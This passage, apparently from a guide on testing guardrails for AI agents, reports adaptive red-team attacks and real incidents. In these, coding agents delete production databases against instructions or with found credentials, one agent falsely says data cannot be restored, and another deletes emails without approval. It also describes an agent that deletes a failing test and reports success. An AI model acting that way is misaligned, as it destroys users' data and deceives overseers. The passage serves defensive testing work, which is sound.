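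Each run gets one of five outcomes: safe completion, correct refusal, unsafe completion, over-refusal, or indeterminate. A run is indeterminate if a technical fault cut it short. A company should use this category too, because if the bank's website was down, the missing payment doesn't show whether the gate works.

Every model acted unsafely more often when the attacking user could read its replies and adapt to them. The rate rose from 1% to 4% of attacks for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 11% to 22% for GPT-4o. Longer conversations also led to more failures. GPT-4o's rate was only 5% when the test stopped after one turn, so a short test would have missed most of its failures.

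Repeating the same attack exposed more failures. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 3% of the combinations of scenario and attack when Asif and colleagues ran each once, and at least once in 11% when they ran each ten times. If every combination had the same 3% risk on each run, about 26% would have failed at least once in ten runs. The failures therefore seem to be concentrated in certain combinations. After a few repeats, an engineer will probably learn more from testing new scenarios than from repeating old ones.

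Some of the published rates contradict each other. Llama-3.3-70B is reported to have completed 97% of harmless runs and wrongly refused 10% of them, though each run can have only one outcome. GPT-5.6 Sol is reported to have refused and then acted unsafely in 4% of attacks, but to have acted unsafely in only 2% overall. Asif and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The effects of length and adaptation appear in all 13 models, which makes them more believable than any single percentage.

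A company could combine the two designs by letting an adaptive user attack its agent while different checks are switched on. This test would be demanding, but it could still miss several kinds of failure.

### Deleted databases and effects that bypass the gate

In July 2025, a coding agent on the development platform Replit deleted the production database behind a company's live application. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the system, and despite repeated instructions not to. It then falsely told the user that the data could not be restored. A single-step check could have prevented the deletion without any history of the run, by reading the freeze from a setting outside the agent and blocking every destructive database command while the freeze was on.

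In April 2026, a coding agent at the company PocketOS hit a credential problem while working on a test system. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database. Railway, which hosted the data, describes the incident in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token gave access to PocketOS's entire Railway account. Deleting a volume through Railway's website took effect only after 48 hours, but the agent called Railway's API directly, which deleted the volume immediately. Railway recovered the data and added the same delay to the API.

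A single-step check would have been enough here too, but only if it covered the route the agent used. A gate on the agent's deployment tool would have missed a request sent from the command line. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) observes that in both incidents and a third, instructions failed to stop the agent, and the data survived in a layer the agent couldn't reach.

This kind of failure happens when an agent can produce the same effect by more than one route and at least one route is unguarded. An engineer can detect it by comparing the trace with the outside system's records. A payment that appears on the bank statement but not in the trace, for example, bypassed the gate. Keeping credentials away from the agent removes most such routes, and a delay at the bank or hosting company protects against the rest.

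### States the model omits and data that goes out of date

A reachability check might allow an agent to delete a database because the company can restore it from a backup. At PocketOS, the volume that held the database also held its backups, so one request deleted both. A check that models the database and its backups as independent would wrongly classify that deletion as reversible.

A rehearsal can expose such an omission. The engineer deletes a copy of the system and tries to restore it using only what should remain according to the model. For the purchasing assistant, the engineer places a small real order and tries to cancel it at 16:25. If the supplier refuses, the model is wrong. Storing backups under separate credentials also makes the model's assumption more likely to be true.

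Other failures start with outdated information. In February 2026, a coding agent moving DataTalks.Club's infrastructure ran a command that deletes everything listed in a record of the system, and the record was out of date. The command deleted the production database and its automatic snapshots. The data came back a day later only because Amazon's support team had an internal snapshot. A gate that compared the list with the live account just before the deletion could have detected that the list included the production database. A reachability check could also have detected that no snapshot under the customer's control would survive.

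Approvals also go out of date. In one *BLINDSPOT* attack, the user refers to a manager's expired permission to share a file as though it were still valid. Zhu and Wang's version numbers also protect the last step before an action. The gate reserves one exact action, and any version change before the action takes effect cancels the reservation. To test this, an engineer can remove a supplier from the approved list after the gate has reserved a payment to that supplier.

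### Harmful content inside a permitted action

The email to the auditor passes the recipient check because the auditor is on the approved list, but the harm is in the text, which that check doesn't read. Harmful shell commands can pass a check in the same way, because one permitted command can do many things.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) examines whether records of the agent's actions could have revealed a broken promise in nine real incidents. In one, the agent OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta without her approval. A record of the agent's calls would identify each unapproved deletion if it used an email tool. If it used a shell command, the record would show only that the agent ran an unapproved command, not which emails it deleted.

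In another incident, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol got the location of the user's home folder wrong and then deleted that folder. Requiring approval for the exact command might have helped, but a person who saw only a variable name in the command could easily have approved it. The approval request should show the full path and the number of files the command would delete.

Failures of this kind do not appear among the blocked actions, so somebody has to review a sample of the allowed ones. If one allowed email in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including a harmful one, and a 95% chance requires a sample of about 3,000. It is usually better to leave less room for harmful content. For example, the assistant could report to the auditor using a fixed form with no field for bank details. A judge can then concentrate on the emails that need free text.

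### Harm split across agents, accounts and sessions

Suppose the company runs two purchasing assistants, each with its own gate and counter for rule B. If each assistant pays the same supplier €2,400 in a day, neither gate detects a violation, although the supplier receives €4,800. One assistant can cause the same problem by starting a new session with an empty counter, or by paying into two accounts that belong to one supplier.

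The violation becomes visible when somebody adds up the payments to each supplier on the bank statement. To prevent it, all the gates should share a list of who owns each account and one counter per supplier, updated in a single indivisible step.

Rules can also get lost when agents pass work to each other. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call this constraint drift: a rule still exists somewhere in the system but no longer controls the action it was meant to control. They describe five forms, which can overlap:

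| Form | What goes wrong | Example from a group of coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Memory drift | A summary drops or blurs the rule | "Do not delete outside auth" becomes "clean up irrelevant files" |
| Authority drift | Permissions grow as agents delegate work | Permission to inspect files becomes permission to edit production settings |
| Information-flow drift | Private data moves through an internal channel | One agent sends another a secret key |
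| Accountability drift | The log lacks the reason for an action | Nobody can establish whether a file deletion had authorisation |
| Utility-induced drift | An agent weakens a rule to complete its task | The agent deletes a failing test and reports success |

Memory drift can affect a single agent too. OpenClaw deleted a user's emails, and she attributed this to the agent losing her instruction to wait for approval when it summarised its conversation history. A gate that kept its own copy of the instruction would still have enforced it after the summary.

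Li and colleagues tested information-flow drift on 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a benchmark for privacy in groups of agents. They compared a filter on the final answer with a check on every transfer of data, which removed forbidden details before they moved on. The table shows the share of runs with a leak in each channel:

| Protection | Final answer | Messages between agents | Shared memory |
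|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 68.8% | 46.7% |
| Filter on the final answer | 2.9% | 68.8% | 46.7% |
| Check on every transfer | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% |

The filter made the final answers look safe while the agents continued to pass private data among themselves. However, the strictest version of the transfer check also removed all the information the final answer was allowed to contain. A version with different settings for each channel preserved all of that information and kept leaks within the chosen limit in 98.3% of test runs. These runs were replays, so the agents could not react to the missing details, for example by asking another agent for them.

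To prevent the other forms of drift, Li and colleagues propose storing each rule as a signed record with a version, a scope and an expiry date. When an agent delegates a task, it passes on a limited permission, and the gate checks every critical action against the current rules and that permission. The agent's summary of the rules then has no effect on the decision. This works only if the gate can identify everything an action will do, which they acknowledge is often difficult. Their replay did not test delegation or agents that weaken rules to succeed.

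### Requirements that compare several runs

Suppose the company does not want suppliers to find out the most it would pay. The assistant offers €840 for a printer. This run by itself does not reveal whether the offer gave the limit away, but repeating the negotiation with a different limit might:

| Secret limit | Assistant's offer |
|---|---|
| €900 | €840 |
| €1,200 | €1,120 |

Both offers are about 93% of the limit. A supplier that works out the pattern can calculate the limit from any offer.

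Non-interference is the requirement that a secret must not affect what outsiders can observe. It is a hyperproperty, which means it applies to the whole set of traces a system can produce, whereas Rule A applies to each trace separately. If the assistant always makes the same offer in the same situation, the two negotiations above are enough to show the violation, although neither contains a bad prefix.

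A gate that follows only one run cannot decide such a case, however much memory it has. An assistant that offers €840 regardless of the limit leaks nothing, but its trace can be identical to that of the first negotiation in the table, and the gate would have to allow one and block the other. A memoryless check has the same difficulty with two runs that end in the same action, except that here the missing information is in a different run.

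Before deployment, an engineer can look for leaks by running the same negotiation many times under each of two limits. A language model's offers vary even between identical runs, so the engineer has to compare the spread of offers under each limit rather than a single pair of offers.

During operation, the company can enforce a stricter rule that a gate can check, such as never giving the limit to the agent that writes to suppliers. A separate program could hold the limit and return only yes or no for a quoted price. Each answer still reveals something about the limit, since a refusal suggests that the price was too high. Under complete non-interference, the limit could not affect the decision at all, which would defeat the purpose of having one. The company therefore has to decide how much it is willing to reveal, and could control this by, for instance, restricting the number of quotes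 a supplier may submit.

### Required actions that never happen

If the assistant stops responding at 16:00 and leaves an order unpaid, a test that counts only forbidden tool calls will record a perfect run. The failure appears only if the test continues until 17:00 and reads the order's status from the supplier.

The checks themselves can make an agent miss a deadline. Zhu and Wang's mechanism blocks any change it can't evaluate, and they don't prove that the agent will ever find an acceptable plan. An attacker who can trigger repeated rejections could keep the agent busy until the deadline passes.

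The acceptance test should therefore include three cases: the engineer shuts the assistant down at 16:10, the gate rejects every new proposal, and the supplier's website fails for ten minutes. In each case, the timer outside the agent should still cancel the order before 16:30. For a duty without a deadline, the company can set a time after which the system alerts a person.

### Constraints that are themselves wrong

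Railway's API worked as designed when it deleted the PocketOS database. Its rule was to execute any request with a valid token immediately, and the deletion request had one. A gate that enforced the same rule perfectly would also have allowed the deletion.

A wrong constraint is hard to find by testing because the expected results often come from the constraint itself. If the company writes a cap of €25,000 instead of €2,500 and generates its test cases from that rule, the gate will pass every test. Signs of the error can appear in use, when people keep overriding the same block or damage occurs without any check firing. According to Dantas and colleagues, one of the most important open problems in the field is how to turn requirements into formal rules without changing their meaning.

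Someone who did not write the rules should therefore set the expected results, starting from the damage the company wants to avoid. Real incidents are a good source of test cases. The PocketOS deletion could become two tests, one in which the agent tries to delete a production volume with a token it found by chance, and one in which it deletes a temporary volume with the credential it received for the task. If the gate allows both, the company needs a new rule, and if it blocks both, the existing rule is too broad.
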